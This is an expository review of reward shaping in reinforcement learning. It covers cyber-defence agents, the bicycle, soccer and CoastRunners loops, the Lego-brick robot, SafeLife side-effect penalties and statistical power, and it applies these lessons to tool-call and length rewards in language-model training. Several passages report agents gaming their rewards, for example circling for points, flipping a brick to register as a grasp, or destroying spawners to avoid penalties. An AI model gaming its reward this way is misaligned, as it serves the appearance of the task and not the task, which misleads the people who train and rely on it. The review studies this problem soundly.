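The measure of spread across runs starts with each run's average return over the last fifth of training, Rᵢ, and rescales it:

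R′ᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ)/σ

It then takes the interquartile range of the rescaled returns. Rescaling solves the problem of different scales, but if μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the same 25 runs, as they seem to be in the formula, it also removes the spread that the interquartile range should measure.

Suppose five runs have returns of 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102, and another five have returns of 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200. After rescaling, both sets become −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1.41, with an interquartile range of 1.41, because rescaling preserves only the shape of the distribution. If 20 runs end at 100 and five at 0, the interquartile range is 0, which looks perfectly consistent. If all 25 runs end with the same return, σ is 0 and the formula is undefined.

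Even at face value, this measure doesn't show a clear advantage. The clean-network reward and the per-machine penalty both have a spread of 0.12, and the combined reward has a larger spread.

The counts of successful runs are better evidence because they use the task score. On 50 machines with the attacker first, all 25 runs succeeded with each of the two best rewards, and none did with the dense ones. The Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate the uncertainty in a proportion, for the true success rate is 87% to 100% for each of the two best rewards and 0% to 13% for the dense ones. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses the same method for sets of 50 runs, where the interval for 50 successes is 93% to 100%.

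A reward that succeeds in most runs can still fail severely in the others. When the defender moved first on 50 machines, 23 of the 25 runs with the clean-network reward reached a perfect score of 0, but the average across all 25 was 1.36, so the other two must have averaged 17 compromised machines. The single unsuccessful run with the combined reward had about 20.

In the mixed order, results were inconsistent. The best run with each of these two rewards scored 0.94, while the averages were 26.98 and 18.04.

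### Less favourable results in a second simulator

Bates and colleagues repeated the comparison in MiniCAGE, a more realistic simulator with 13 machines in three subnets and 145 possible actions. An attacker with partial knowledge of the network starts among the users' machines, moves through the enterprise subnet and tries to disrupt the operational server.

They adapted the rewards to this task. The clean-network reward gives +1 if no machine is compromised and the attacker is still in the user subnet. The disaster penalty gives −1 when the attacker disrupts the server. The simulator's default reward penalizes compromised machines and also gives −1 for each restoration and −10 for a disrupted server.

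| Measure | Clean-network reward | Disaster penalty | Combined reward | Default reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised machines | 1.29 | 2.77 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| Compromised machines, worst 5% | 3.11 | 3.64 | 2.93 | 2.02 |
| Server disruptions per episode | 0.28 | 4.93 | 2.56 | 0.03 |
| Spread across runs | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.31 |

The clean-network reward still had the best average, but its lead over the default reward was small. Their 95% confidence intervals, 1.24 to 1.34 and 1.31 to 1.51, overlap slightly. The default reward was much better in the worst 5% of cases, and agents trained with it had about a ninth as many server disruptions.

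The agents penalized only for server disruptions caused the most disruptions. Adding that penalty to the clean-network reward increased disruptions from 0.28 to 2.56 per episode.

The published measure also shows a wider spread across runs for the clean-network and combined rewards than for the default reward, but it has the flaw described above. If the confidence intervals reflect variation between runs, the number of compromised machines varied about half as much with the clean-network reward as with the default one. With the combined reward, it varied slightly more.

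The rewards led to different styles of defence. Agents with the clean-network reward made 63 of their 66 restorations on users' machines, and the attacker gained administrator access to an enterprise machine only 1.3 times per episode. Agents with the default reward made 57 of their 86 restorations in the enterprise subnet, where the attacker gained administrator access 21.8 times per episode. These agents let the attacker further into the network but almost always protected the server.

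Agents with the clean-network reward also made fewer restorations overall, even though only the default reward penalized them. Under the default reward, restoring a user's machine carries the same penalty as leaving it compromised for ten steps, which may explain why agents with that reward concentrated on the enterprise subnet.

Bates and colleagues suggest that better exploration might reduce the server disruptions under sparse rewards. Alternatively, the best way to protect the server above all else might be to sacrifice enterprise machines and keep the attacker busy there, a strategy they consider untenable in a real network.

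Bates and colleagues also scored the agents by the default reward. The clean-network agents had a worse mean than the default agents (−1.37 per step against −0.99) but a better median (−0.97 against −1.09). Bates and colleagues attribute the worse means of sparse rewards to server disruptions. The reported counts don't support this for the clean-network reward, because 0.28 disruptions at −10 each lower the mean by only about 0.03 per step.

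### Penalty size and small bonuses

Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023) changed the default reward of a closely related simulator in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*. They started with the PPO agent that had won a public competition, trained it 15 times per condition, and scored every version with the original penalties.

Some versions changed the size of the penalties, which were originally −0.1, −1 and −10. Others added a bonus to every step that would normally earn 0. The last version added a curiosity bonus, which is larger when the agent fails to predict what it will observe next. One attacker knew the network's layout and headed straight for the server, while the other explored each subnet first. The table shows average scores over 100 steps, and scores closer to zero are better.

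| Reward in training | Direct attacker | Exploring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Original penalties | −15.99 | −17.00 |
| All penalties divided by 10 | −15.95 | −43.70 |
| All penalties multiplied by 10 | −16.13 | −17.24 |
| Only the two larger penalties multiplied by 10 | −15.68 | −42.21 |
| Bonus of 0.1 | −15.46 | −17.01 |
| Bonus of 1 | −15.85 | −17.21 |
| Curiosity bonus | −18.13 | −18.97 |

Dividing every penalty by ten doesn't change the best policy, but it made the agents far worse against the exploring attacker. Against the direct attacker, they still reached the usual score, but more slowly. The researchers suggest that such small rewards gave too weak a signal. Larger penalties sped up early learning against the direct attacker but did not significantly improve the final score.

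Multiplying only the larger penalties changes how the agent should weigh different kinds of damage. This made little difference against the direct attacker but greatly worsened results against the other, so testing against the direct attacker alone would not have revealed the problem.

The small bonuses had little effect on the average score. Against the direct attacker, the standard deviation fell from 5.49 to 4.96 with the smaller bonus, which the researchers took as a sign of more reliable performance. But the standard deviation appears to describe variation between 1,000 test episodes, not between the 15 runs. Against the exploring attacker, it rose from 4.29 to 5.77 with the smaller bonus and to 6.42 with the larger one.

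These tests gave the agents a bonus for quiet steps and kept all the penalties, whereas the 2026 study replaced the dense penalties with sparse rewards. This may be why a similar positive reward mattered much more in that study, although the agents, attackers and task scores also differed.

### Random penalties for a sliding robot

In *Effects of Sparse Rewards of Different Magnitudes in the Speed of Learning*, Vargas, Andjelic and Barati Farimani (2020) trained a simulated robot arm to slide an object to a target and added penalties at random steps, regardless of what the arm was doing. The original reward was −1 at every step until the object reached the target and 0 while it stayed there.

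The experiments used an actor-critic method with hindsight experience replay, which relabels failed attempts as if the place where the object ended up had been the target. About 80% of the training data were relabelled steps with a fixed reward of 0, which the extra penalties did not affect.

| Extra reward | Share of steps that received it | Success rate in testing |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 39% |
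| −1 at any step | 100% | 73% |
| −5 before the target | 100% | 69% |
| −10 before the target | 30% | 67% |
| −10 before the target | 100% | 52% |
| −15 before the target | 100% | 46% |
| +1 before the target | 100% | 0.2% |

Extra penalties helped up to a point, after which larger or more frequent ones helped less. They probably helped because they lowered the reward for ordinary failures while relabelled successes stayed at 0, which widened the gap between failure and success. A bonus of +1 before the target closed that gap by raising the reward for failure to 0, so the agent had no reason to reach the target.

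Randomness may not matter much in this account. A penalty of −10 on 30% of steps lowers the average reward by 3, the same amount as a penalty of −3 on every step. Several of the best results came from penalties at every step, so the experiment doesn't show that unpredictability itself helps.

Vargas and colleagues also claimed that the extra penalties reduced the variation from seed to seed. Their experiment could not show this, because they trained every condition from one common seed. They used five other seeds for testing, but those changed only the test episodes.

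Each condition was run only once, so even the success rates are uncertain. When a −1 penalty applied to 100%, 90% and 70% of steps before the target, the success rates were 59%, 40% and 59%. Five different penalty schemes also have identical test scores and success rates to three decimal places, which would be very unlikely if each came from its own training run. Nearly all the penalties that applied before the target did better than no penalty, so some benefit is plausible, but the results are not reliable enough to identify the best penalty.

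### How many runs does a comparison need?

The answer depends on how large the difference is compared with the spread between runs. A standard calculation appears in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/Δ² ≈ 15.7(σ/Δ)²

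runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. If σ is 5 percentage points, this gives 16 runs for a difference of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs.

The same reasoning applies to the MiniCAGE results. If the confidence intervals reflect variation between runs, the standard deviations were about 0.13 for the clean-network reward and 0.26 for the default reward. Detecting a difference of 0.12 compromised machines would then take about 45 runs per reward, and detecting the 0.06 difference between the combined and default rewards would take more than 350. With 25 runs per reward, the study could easily have missed either difference. The gap between 25 successes and none on the 50-machine network, however, is very unlikely to be due to chance.

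Comparing the shares of runs that succeed takes an especially large sample when the difference is moderate. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares agents with and without memory, reports that 93 seeds are needed to detect a difference of 10 percentage points in the share of runs that learn the task, and 369 to detect a difference of 5 points. Checking whether the result holds on other maps requires more test maps rather than more seeds. Similarly, a defender's results against one attacker may not carry over to another.

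Experiments with few runs can miss real differences or make results look more certain than they are. In simulations for *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026), a test with five seeds detected a 1.5-fold difference in worst-case results only 33% of the time, compared with 69% for ten seeds and 84% for fifteen. On two tasks in *CRAX* (2026), a set of benchmark tasks for safe reinforcement learning, three runs happened to agree and produced a narrow confidence interval, which the next 17 runs contradicted.

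*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends running a pilot of about ten seeds to estimate the spread, then calculating how many more the comparison needs. A study that compares many rewards also needs a stricter significance threshold for each comparison. Five rewards form ten pairs, and if none of them truly differed, ten independent tests at the 5% level would have a 40% chance of finding at least one false difference. Chan and colleagues recommend correcting for this, and they used 30 runs per algorithm on each of their simulated control tasks.

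An experiment needs many runs to detect occasional failures reliably. If one run in ten fails, an experiment with five runs has a 59% chance of seeing no failures. With 25 runs the chance is 7%, and it takes 29 runs to bring it below 5%.

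## What unintended behaviour do added rewards produce?

When a trained agent does something its designers didn't want, the cause may be the added reward or the task's own reward. If the task's own reward already favours the behaviour, removing the shaping would not help. The most direct way to find out is a control run that trains an identical agent without the added reward. The block-stacking and SafeLife studies below included such runs. In other well-known cases, we have to infer the cause from what the agent was rewarded for, and retellings often change that detail.

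### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) used Sarsa, a value-based method, to train an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

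Suppose an agent riding a bicycle toward a distant goal receives a reward of 1 for each metre of progress and no penalty for moving away. If it rides in a circle with a radius of 30 metres, half of each lap brings it 60 metres closer to the goal and the other half takes it 60 metres farther away. The agent earns 60 per lap but ends each lap where it started. A penalty of 1 for each metre lost would bring the total for a lap to zero, as potential-based shaping does when there is no discounting.

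A step penalty doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to repeat such a loop. In lecture slides on the theorem of Ng and colleagues, Klassen gives an example in which every move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and each move in the right direction adds 3. One step forward and one step back then give a total reward of 2 − 1 = 1. Without a discount, the agent can always increase its return by repeating these two steps once more before it goes to the goal. The loop would lower the return only if the penalty exceeded 1.5 per move.

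In Parr's version of the bicycle story, the added reward is instead for balancing, and the agent rides in circles because turning towards the goal risks a fall. Such a reward would be a survival bonus and would need a different fix. Penalising the agent for riding away from the goal would fix the reward that Randløv and Alstrøm described, but an agent rewarded for balancing could still do well by riding around safely.

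### The soccer player that kept touching the ball

Ng and colleagues reported a much shorter loop in 1999, in a soccer agent that received a bonus for touching the ball. As Parr describes it, the agent "vibrates" against the ball and never tries to score. Scoring takes many steps and may fail, whereas the next touch is one step away. If a goal earns a reward of 1 and a touch earns 0.01, a hundred touches earn as much as a goal.

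The added reward causes this failure, since an agent rewarded only for goals would get no reward for extra touches. But the case is anecdotal, with no figures for how often it happened.

In *Evolving Team Darwin United*, Andre and Teller (1999) gave soccer teams credit for touching the ball without creating a loop. They used genetic programming, a form of policy search that recombines and mutates computer programs. They scored each team on a list of achievements, scaled so that each one mattered more than all the earlier ones combined. Getting near the ball was worth up to a thousandth of a point, and kicking it was worth up to a hundredth, however many kicks the players made. Each goal was worth a full point, and winning was worth more.

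Capping the total reward for kicks matters as much as keeping each reward small. If every kick earned 0.01, a player could still make up for a missing goal by kicking a hundred times, but a limit of 0.01 on the total for all kicks prevents this. Andre and Teller say that once a team learned to score, the smaller rewards had no appreciable effect on its evaluation.

Other rules had gaps that a program could exploit. To discourage idle players, Andre and Teller penalised any player that didn't turn and run forward at least once each during a game. A player could avoid the penalty by turning once, running forward once and then standing still, but the remaining scores gave it a reason to play.

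The team finished behind 17 others at the 1998 RoboCup, a robot soccer championship, with one win, one loss and one draw. Andre and Teller did not report evolving a team without the partial scores, so the result doesn't show how much those scores helped. They also gave the first generation simple routines for running to the ball and kicking it, because these skills were very slow to evolve.

### The boat that circled for points

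OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20% higher than human players.

OpenAI trained the agent on the game's own score, which awards points for hitting targets and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that a high score would mean a good race. DeepMind (2020) describes the reward differently, as a shaping reward for hitting blocks along the track.

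For the agent, the targets were the task reward, though the confusion is understandable because the game's designers may well have used them to guide players along the route. Unlike removing the bicycle's progress bonus, removing the targets would not have left a sound reward. The agent's designer would have had to write a new one, for example for finishing quickly.

OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. A person could have given low ratings to whole episodes in which the boat never finished. Feedback on single actions is riskier, because people often give rewards in patterns that also create loops.

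### Why people create reward loops

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to reach a house by following a path and staying out of the garden. In each of 24 trials, a dog took one step, and the participant responded on a scale from a mild shock (−1) through doing nothing (0) to a few treats (+1). The trials covered every possible step on the small grid, so the researchers could calculate a dog's total reward for any route.

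One study examined a six-step loop in which a dog followed the path and then returned through the garden to its starting point. Participants' responses gave this loop an average total reward of +1.20, and 36 of the 39 participants gave it a positive total. A dog that maximised its reward would therefore keep repeating the loop.

Ho and colleagues attribute this to the way people use rewards. A participant who praises a step means that it was the right thing to do. A learner that interprets praise this way repeats the correct step in each place and reaches the house. A reinforcement-learning agent adds the praise up, so it can gain by going back to earn it again. The two learners behave differently only if the agent gives enough weight to future rewards. With a discount factor of 0, the agent would also choose the praised steps.

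Participants seemed to think that dogs care about future rewards. When Ho and colleagues asked, 92% said a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing. At half a point each, that sequence adds up to +1, so the rewards outweigh the punishments, as they do in the loop.

Participants gave feedback in two main patterns. Seventeen rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another 17 rewarded any step that stayed on the path, including steps away from the house, so a dog could collect rewards by pacing back and forth. Most of these 17 had mentioned the house when they described the task beforehand, so they probably understood it. Only one participant gave feedback that suited a reward-maximising learner.

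For such a learner, a person's feedback works better as an advantage than as a reward. With the ideal potential described earlier, no action earns more than 0, so the learner can't gain reward by repeating a loop of actions. Praise for each correct step exceeds that limit, even if the person also punishes mistakes.

In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days. As the dog improved, they gave smaller rewards for correct steps, but the rewards stayed above zero. When the dog walked the loop on the last day, 24 of the 37 still gave it a positive total reward. The average total was +0.67.

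The researchers scripted the dogs' movements in both experiments, so no agent learned from this feedback. The results show that people create loops that yield a net positive reward, but they don't measure how often an agent would find them. Ho, Cushman and colleagues later returned to the same question in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements* and, as the title indicates, reached the same view.

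### The robot that flipped the brick

An agent can also earn a reward for a subgoal in a way that doesn't help with the task. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. They used an actor-critic method, in which the policy follows the gradient of a learned value estimate. Each episode lasted 150 steps, and at every step the arm received a reward based on its progress through the task.

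They compared four reward schemes, with ten agents for each:

| Rewards available at each step | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| 1 for stacked bricks | No progress on the task |
| The same, plus 0.25 for a lifted brick | To grasp the brick, but very slowly |
| The same, plus 0.125 for reaching the brick | To grasp it much sooner, but nothing further |
| The same, plus rewards that rose smoothly as the gripper neared the first brick and the first brick neared the second | The whole task |

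Popov and colleagues ran into several failures while designing these rewards. In one, the arm flipped the brick over instead of picking it up. The grasping reward was supposed to require lifting the brick, because the researchers reasoned that a brick could be 3 centimetres above the table only if the arm was holding it. But they had calculated the reward from the wrong reference point on the brick, and flipping the brick presumably raised that point enough to count as a grasp.

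In another failure, the arm picked up the brick, but with a grip that made stacking impossible. The reward was the same whether or not the grip allowed stacking, so the agent had no reason to prefer the useful grip, which was more difficult, until it had learned to stack.

A third agent held on to the brick and never stacked it, because it would have lost the grasping reward before it earned the stacking reward. Suppose that 100 steps remain, that releasing and placing the brick takes five steps without reward, and that a failed attempt earns nothing more. Holding the brick earns 100 × 0.25 = 25. Stacking it successfully earns 95. If attempts succeed with probability p, stacking is better only when

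95p > 25, which means p > 0.26

An agent that succeeds less often earns more by holding the brick than by trying to stack it, even though stacking it would earn a skilled agent almost four times as much as holding it. This resembles the inaction trap, except that the agent avoids trying because of a bonus for partial success instead of a penalty for mistakes.

In the control run, agents with no added reward didn't flip the brick or hold on to it for the bonus, but they didn't learn the task either. The added rewards caused the unwanted behaviour, but a better set of them made success possible. Popov and colleagues showed the failures in a video but did not report how many runs produced each one.

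However, the agents could learn to control the arm without shaping. When the researchers started episodes at random points along successful attempts, all the agents learned to stack the bricks with only the reward for stacking, because the difficulty had been reaching that reward for the first time.

### Side-effect penalties in SafeLife

The usual problem with penalties is that they measure something slightly different from the harm the designer wants to prevent. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a grid game for studying this. Cells appear and die depending on their neighbours, according to the rules of Conway's Game of Life. The agent earns 3 points for each living cell it creates in a target area or 1 point for each unwanted red cell it removes, and loses the same points if its work is undone. It earns nothing for sparing green patterns in its way.

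Agents trained with PPO on these rewards alone learned the tasks but destroyed many green patterns, because the task reward does not account for the patterns. Wainwright and Eckersley left them out deliberately to test whether an agent could learn to avoid side effects that nobody had listed for it.

The task reward also often left agents stuck guarding their patterns when the discount factor was small. The agent freezes the cells around it, so it can keep an unstable pattern alive by standing next to it. At γ = 0.9, losing one target cell now loses the agent 3 points, while creating another in 20 steps has a present value of only 0.36 points. The agent would need to expect nine new cells to make leaving worthwhile. At γ = 0.97, the value Wainwright and Eckersley chose, two would be enough.

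They then added a penalty of λ for each cell that differed from its starting state, and an equal credit if the cell returned to that state. This stops the agent from earning credit by repeatedly damaging and repairing a pattern. Without a discount, the total penalty for an episode is λ times the number of cells that differ at the end. On levels where nothing changed by itself, a λ of 1 gave a reasonable compromise between completing the task and preserving the green patterns, although the agents still did a lot of damage. With larger penalties, the agents tended towards inaction.

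The penalty caused new problems on levels with spawners, cells that randomly create new life around them. Cells that a spawner fills also differ from their starting state, so the agent is penalized for changes it didn't make. Wainwright and Eckersley found that such an agent would destroy the spawners rather than let them create patterns. If a spawner would fill 20 cells, then at λ = 1 destroying it adds a penalty of 1 for the changed spawner and avoids a penalty of 20. The net gain is 19, more than the reward of 18 for filling six target cells.

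Agents with the penalty did more damage to the spawners' yellow patterns than agents without it. Penalties also accumulated soon after each level began, which discouraged agents from moving on to a new one. The control agents had no penalty, so these failures come from the added reward. The comparison used 100 levels, each played ten times, but each published score distribution comes from a single trained agent, so the distributions don't show how much results vary between training runs.

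### The trade-off between reward and side effects

Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports what happened when λ varied over many training runs. The hardest task was to create patterns on levels with spawners. Agents could earn a moderately high reward or cause few side effects, but none did both. The overall score was

75R + 25(1 − L/1000) − 200S

where R is the reward, L is the length of the episode and S measures side effects. An agent that does nothing for 1,000 steps scores 0, and every trained agent scored less than that. With R = 1 and L = 500, an agent has 87.5 points before side effects, so it falls below zero if S exceeds 0.44. The weight of 200 is a choice, and a smaller one would make some agents look better, but it wouldn't change the trade-off between R and S.

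Removing red patterns was easier, and most agents had positive scores. In this task, the size of the penalty, λ, made little difference until it reached about 0.35. Above that, performance dropped quickly, and side effects fell to near zero only after the agents had largely stopped doing the task. For values in between, agents did worse on both performance and side effects. Raising the penalty step by step would not have produced a good compromise.

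In a third task, the agent only had to reach an exit. It could walk through fragile green patterns or through yellow ones that would soon grow back. A larger penalty reduced side effects somewhat, but agents didn't reliably choose the yellow route at any setting. A penalty for any change works poorly here because it doesn't distinguish lasting damage from damage that repairs itself.

It would be easy to conclude that agents have to give up reward to avoid side effects. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, showed that this depends on the penalty. They tested a method called attainable utility preservation, which trains on

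r − λ|Q(s, a) − Q(s, nothing)|

where Q estimates how well the agent could still achieve an unrelated, automatically generated goal after an action. The penalty is large if the action changes that ability compared with doing nothing. Cells that a spawner would have filled anyway add little to it, because they appear in both cases.

On pattern creation with spawners, agents with this penalty earned 111% of the reward of unpenalised PPO agents and caused 39% of the side effects. Agents penalised for any change from the starting state usually earned no reward. Each result is an average over five runs on each of four sets of levels.

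The advantage was smaller or absent on other tasks. On a harder version of pattern creation without spawners, the method cut side effects to 63% of the PPO level but also lowered the reward. On an easy removal task, it avoided only a quarter of the side effects, and the simple penalty did much better. Turner and colleagues also tested the agents on the same eight levels used for training, which is an easier test than new levels. As the penalty weight λ increased, the agents first became more cautious and finally stopped moving.

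Comparing each action with doing nothing can also mislead an agent. Wainwright and Eckersley give the example of a driver who judges how disruptive an action is by comparing its effects with what would happen if the driver stopped acting at that moment. Taking both hands off the wheel then counts as the least disruptive choice, even though it causes a crash.

### Small bonuses and penalties in language models

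The same problems can arise when a language model earns small rewards for using a tool, following a format or keeping answers short. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and each tool call earns 0.05, with a limit of 40 calls. A wrong answer after 40 calls earns 2, while a correct answer after four calls earns 1.2. This scheme rewards the model for calling the tool even when it doesn't need the results. If only the first call is rewarded, a wrong answer can earn at most 0.05.

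Hu and colleagues' progress reward for computer tasks avoids this loop because it depends only on the last score. A model therefore gains nothing by deleting a file and restoring it.

Group relative policy optimization normalises rewards within each group of answers, so even a tiny length penalty can have a large effect. Suppose a model gives eight wrong answers to a hard problem, four of 500 tokens and four of 1,500. A penalty of 0.0001 per token gives the short answers a reward of −0.05 and the long ones −0.15, which normalisation turns into advantages of +1 and −1. The model therefore learns to stop sooner on the problems it fails most often.

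If two of the eight answers were correct, the standard deviation would be about 0.43, and the same difference in length would change the advantage by only about 0.23. The penalty is therefore almost nine times as strong when none of the answers is correct. Applying the penalty only to correct answers would prevent this, because all wrong answers would then get the same reward.

A format reward has a similar effect. When all the answers in a group are wrong, the update makes every token in the correctly formatted ones more likely, including the mistaken reasoning.

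These calculations show the direction in which the reward changes the model's behaviour, but not the size of the change. The size also depends on how often the model already produces the rewarded behaviour, since training can't reinforce a second tool call if the model never makes one.

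## How can designers find added rewards that help?

Most designers find a reward by trial and error. They write one, train an agent, watch what it does and change the numbers. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 22 had refined their latest reward this way. Six had used the return from the reward they were editing as a guide, although that return can rise while performance gets worse.

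### Rewards that fit only one learner

Booth and colleagues tested whether a good reward stays good when the learner changes, using a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The task score is the number of steps in a 200-step episode on which the agent isn't hungry. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

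The researchers trained ten Q-learning agents on each of 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by task score. They then changed one setting and ranked the functions again. They also compared four algorithms on 107 functions written by human experts. A rank correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same, and 0 means the two orders were unrelated.

| Change of learner | Reward functions | Rank correlation |
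|---|---|---|
| Discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor from 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO to A2C, another actor-critic method | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO to Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO to a double deep Q-network | 107 | −0.04 |

Random variation between runs also lowers these correlations, but the largest differences appeared again in 1,000 further runs. One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 2,000 episodes with this function, agents with a discount factor of 0.8 were fed on about 94,000 steps, compared with 13,000 for agents with a factor of 0.99.

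This is probably because a Q-learner keeps exploring until its estimates fully reflect the penalties. An endless series of −1 rewards has a discounted sum of −5 at γ = 0.8 and −100 at γ = 0.99, and an estimate that starts near zero needs about 20 times as many updates to reach −100 as to reach −5.

Policy gradients and policy search respond differently to the same penalties, so a designer who tunes the penalty sizes for one algorithm is partly compensating for that algorithm's quirks.

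Thirty experts, most of them PhD students, then had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. Every available algorithm could learn from the task score alone, but 97% of the experts shaped the reward.

Booth and colleagues looked for overfitting among the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. They retrained agents on all of these experts' rewards with three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 experts (68%), a discarded reward beat the submitted one by at least 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 episodes with at least one algorithm. The test is lenient, because 20,000 steps is only four per episode and each discarded reward had three chances to pass. But some gaps were much larger. One expert replaced a reward with one roughly 100 times as large, and the deep Q-network's score fell from 138,092 to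 1,031.

53% of the experts submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong when food and water were at opposite corners. One such reward gave 0.5 per step to an agent that was hungry but not thirsty. If the food is three steps from the water, the agent has a 73% chance of arriving before it gets thirsty. The chance falls to 39% at nine steps, and the agent then earns more by waiting by the water and collecting 0.5 per step.

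Most experts (83%) set the reward values by judging how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. The people who trained virtual dogs made the same mistake.

Booth and colleagues recommend specifying one reward to define the task and another as a setting of the learner, and retuning the second whenever the learner changes. The task score itself was the best of the 107 reward functions for both PPO and A2C, which supports trying a sparse reward first.

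### Learning the weight of a shaping reward

Instead of tuning a shaping reward by hand, a designer can let the algorithm decide how much of it to use. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, train the agent on

r′ = r + z(s, a)F(s, a)

where z is a learned weight that can differ between situations and can be negative. The problem has two levels. The policy maximises the weighted reward r′, and the weights maximise the task return of the policy that results.

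Each round of training has three steps. The agent acts and updates its policy with the weighted reward. The updated policy then acts again, and the algorithm records only the task reward. Finally, the algorithm changes the weights in the direction that would have made the policy update better for the task. If there is only one weight, this change is proportional to

∇J(θ′) · Σᵢ Fᵢ ∇ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

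The first factor is the direction the new policy should move to raise the task return J. The sum is the direction the shaping rewards pushed the old policy, where Fᵢ is the discounted shaping reward from action i onwards. The weight rises if the two directions agree and falls if they conflict.

Suppose an agent picks one of two actions with equal probability. The better action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, but a badly designed shaping reward subtracts 0.1 from the better one. For a parameter that raises the probability of the better action, the task gradient is 0.25 and the shaping reward contributes −0.025 on average. The product of these two numbers is negative, so the weight on the shaping reward falls. Once the weight drops below zero, the penalty for the better action becomes a bonus.

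The researchers tested this with PPO on a version of Cart Pole in which the agent receives −1 when the pole falls and 0 otherwise. They ran each method 20 times. When they added a helpful bonus of 0.1 for pushing the cart in the direction that straightens the pole, one version of the method raised the average weight from 1 to 1.5, and another raised it to 1.8.

They then replaced the bonus with a penalty of 0.1 for the same correct pushes. Agents that simply added this penalty to the reward or converted it into a potential performed poorly throughout. In the versions that learned how to weight the penalty, the average weight became negative. When the agent could choose how hard to push, two of these versions kept the pole up for around 180 of 200 steps, close to PPO without shaping, and a third reached 130. When it could choose only the direction, the two better versions beat PPO without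 shaping.

This harmful reward was easy to repair because it was the helpful one with its sign reversed. On both tests, the agent learned faster and better with a single weight for all situations than with the full method. The full method was better when the shaping reward was helpful for a pole leaning right and harmful for one leaning left, which no single weight can correct.

The designer still has to supply the shaping reward and a task reward that the agent encounters. In Cart Pole, an untrained agent drops the pole in its first episodes. If the only reward were at a goal the agent had never reached, the task gradient would be zero and the weights would not change.

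The method also needs a second batch of experience in each round and a second set of value estimates. The amount of computation depends on how far back it traces the influence of the weights on the policy. The version that needs the least makes the weight an input to the policy, and its computation grows with the number of parameters in the weight function. Another version differentiates through the latest policy update, and its computation grows with the batch size times the total number of parameters in the policy and the weight function. A third version traces all earlier updates too. Without approximations, its computation grows with the cube of the number of policy parameters, so doubling the size of the policy multiplies the computation by eight.

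### Setting a floor under the task score

A useful shaping reward can hold back an agent that no longer needs it. For example, a reward for walking like a human may keep a robot from discovering a faster gait. The usual compromise is a weighted sum, J + λH, where J is the task return, H is the return from the added rewards, and the designer picks λ. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, instead solve

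maximise J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

where π_H is a second policy that trains on the added rewards alone. The main policy may pursue the added rewards only as long as it does at least as well on the task as π_H.

A multiplier α, which starts at 0 and can't go below it, enforces this. The main policy trains on (1 + α)r + F, and after each round α changes to

α ← α − η[J(π) − J(π_H)]

If the main policy succeeds in 30% of episodes and π_H in 50%, α rises by 0.2η and the task reward gets more weight. When the main policy succeeds more often than π_H, α falls. Each policy collects half of every batch. Both policies learn from the whole batch, with a correction for which policy chose each action.

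Lee and colleagues implemented this with PPO and compared it with other uses of the same rewards on 29 simulated robot tasks, with five runs per task. The added rewards came from the benchmarks' designers, who had tuned them heavily. The table shows the average task score over the middle half of the runs. A random policy scores 0, and the average policy trained only on the added rewards scores 1.

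| Training reward | Task score |
|---|---|
| Task and added rewards, with the floor | 1.13 |
| Added rewards only | 0.98 |
| Task and added rewards, equal weights | 0.84 |
| Task reward only | 0.17 |
| Task reward plus potential-based shaping | 0.02 |

The comparison with the weighted sum is less decisive than it looks, because Lee and colleagues chose λ = 1 for working best on three of the tasks and then used it for all 29. Tuning λ for each task might have made the weighted sum perform as well as their method, but it would take many more training runs. The potential-based version used each step's added reward as the potential, although the designers had not written the reward for that purpose.

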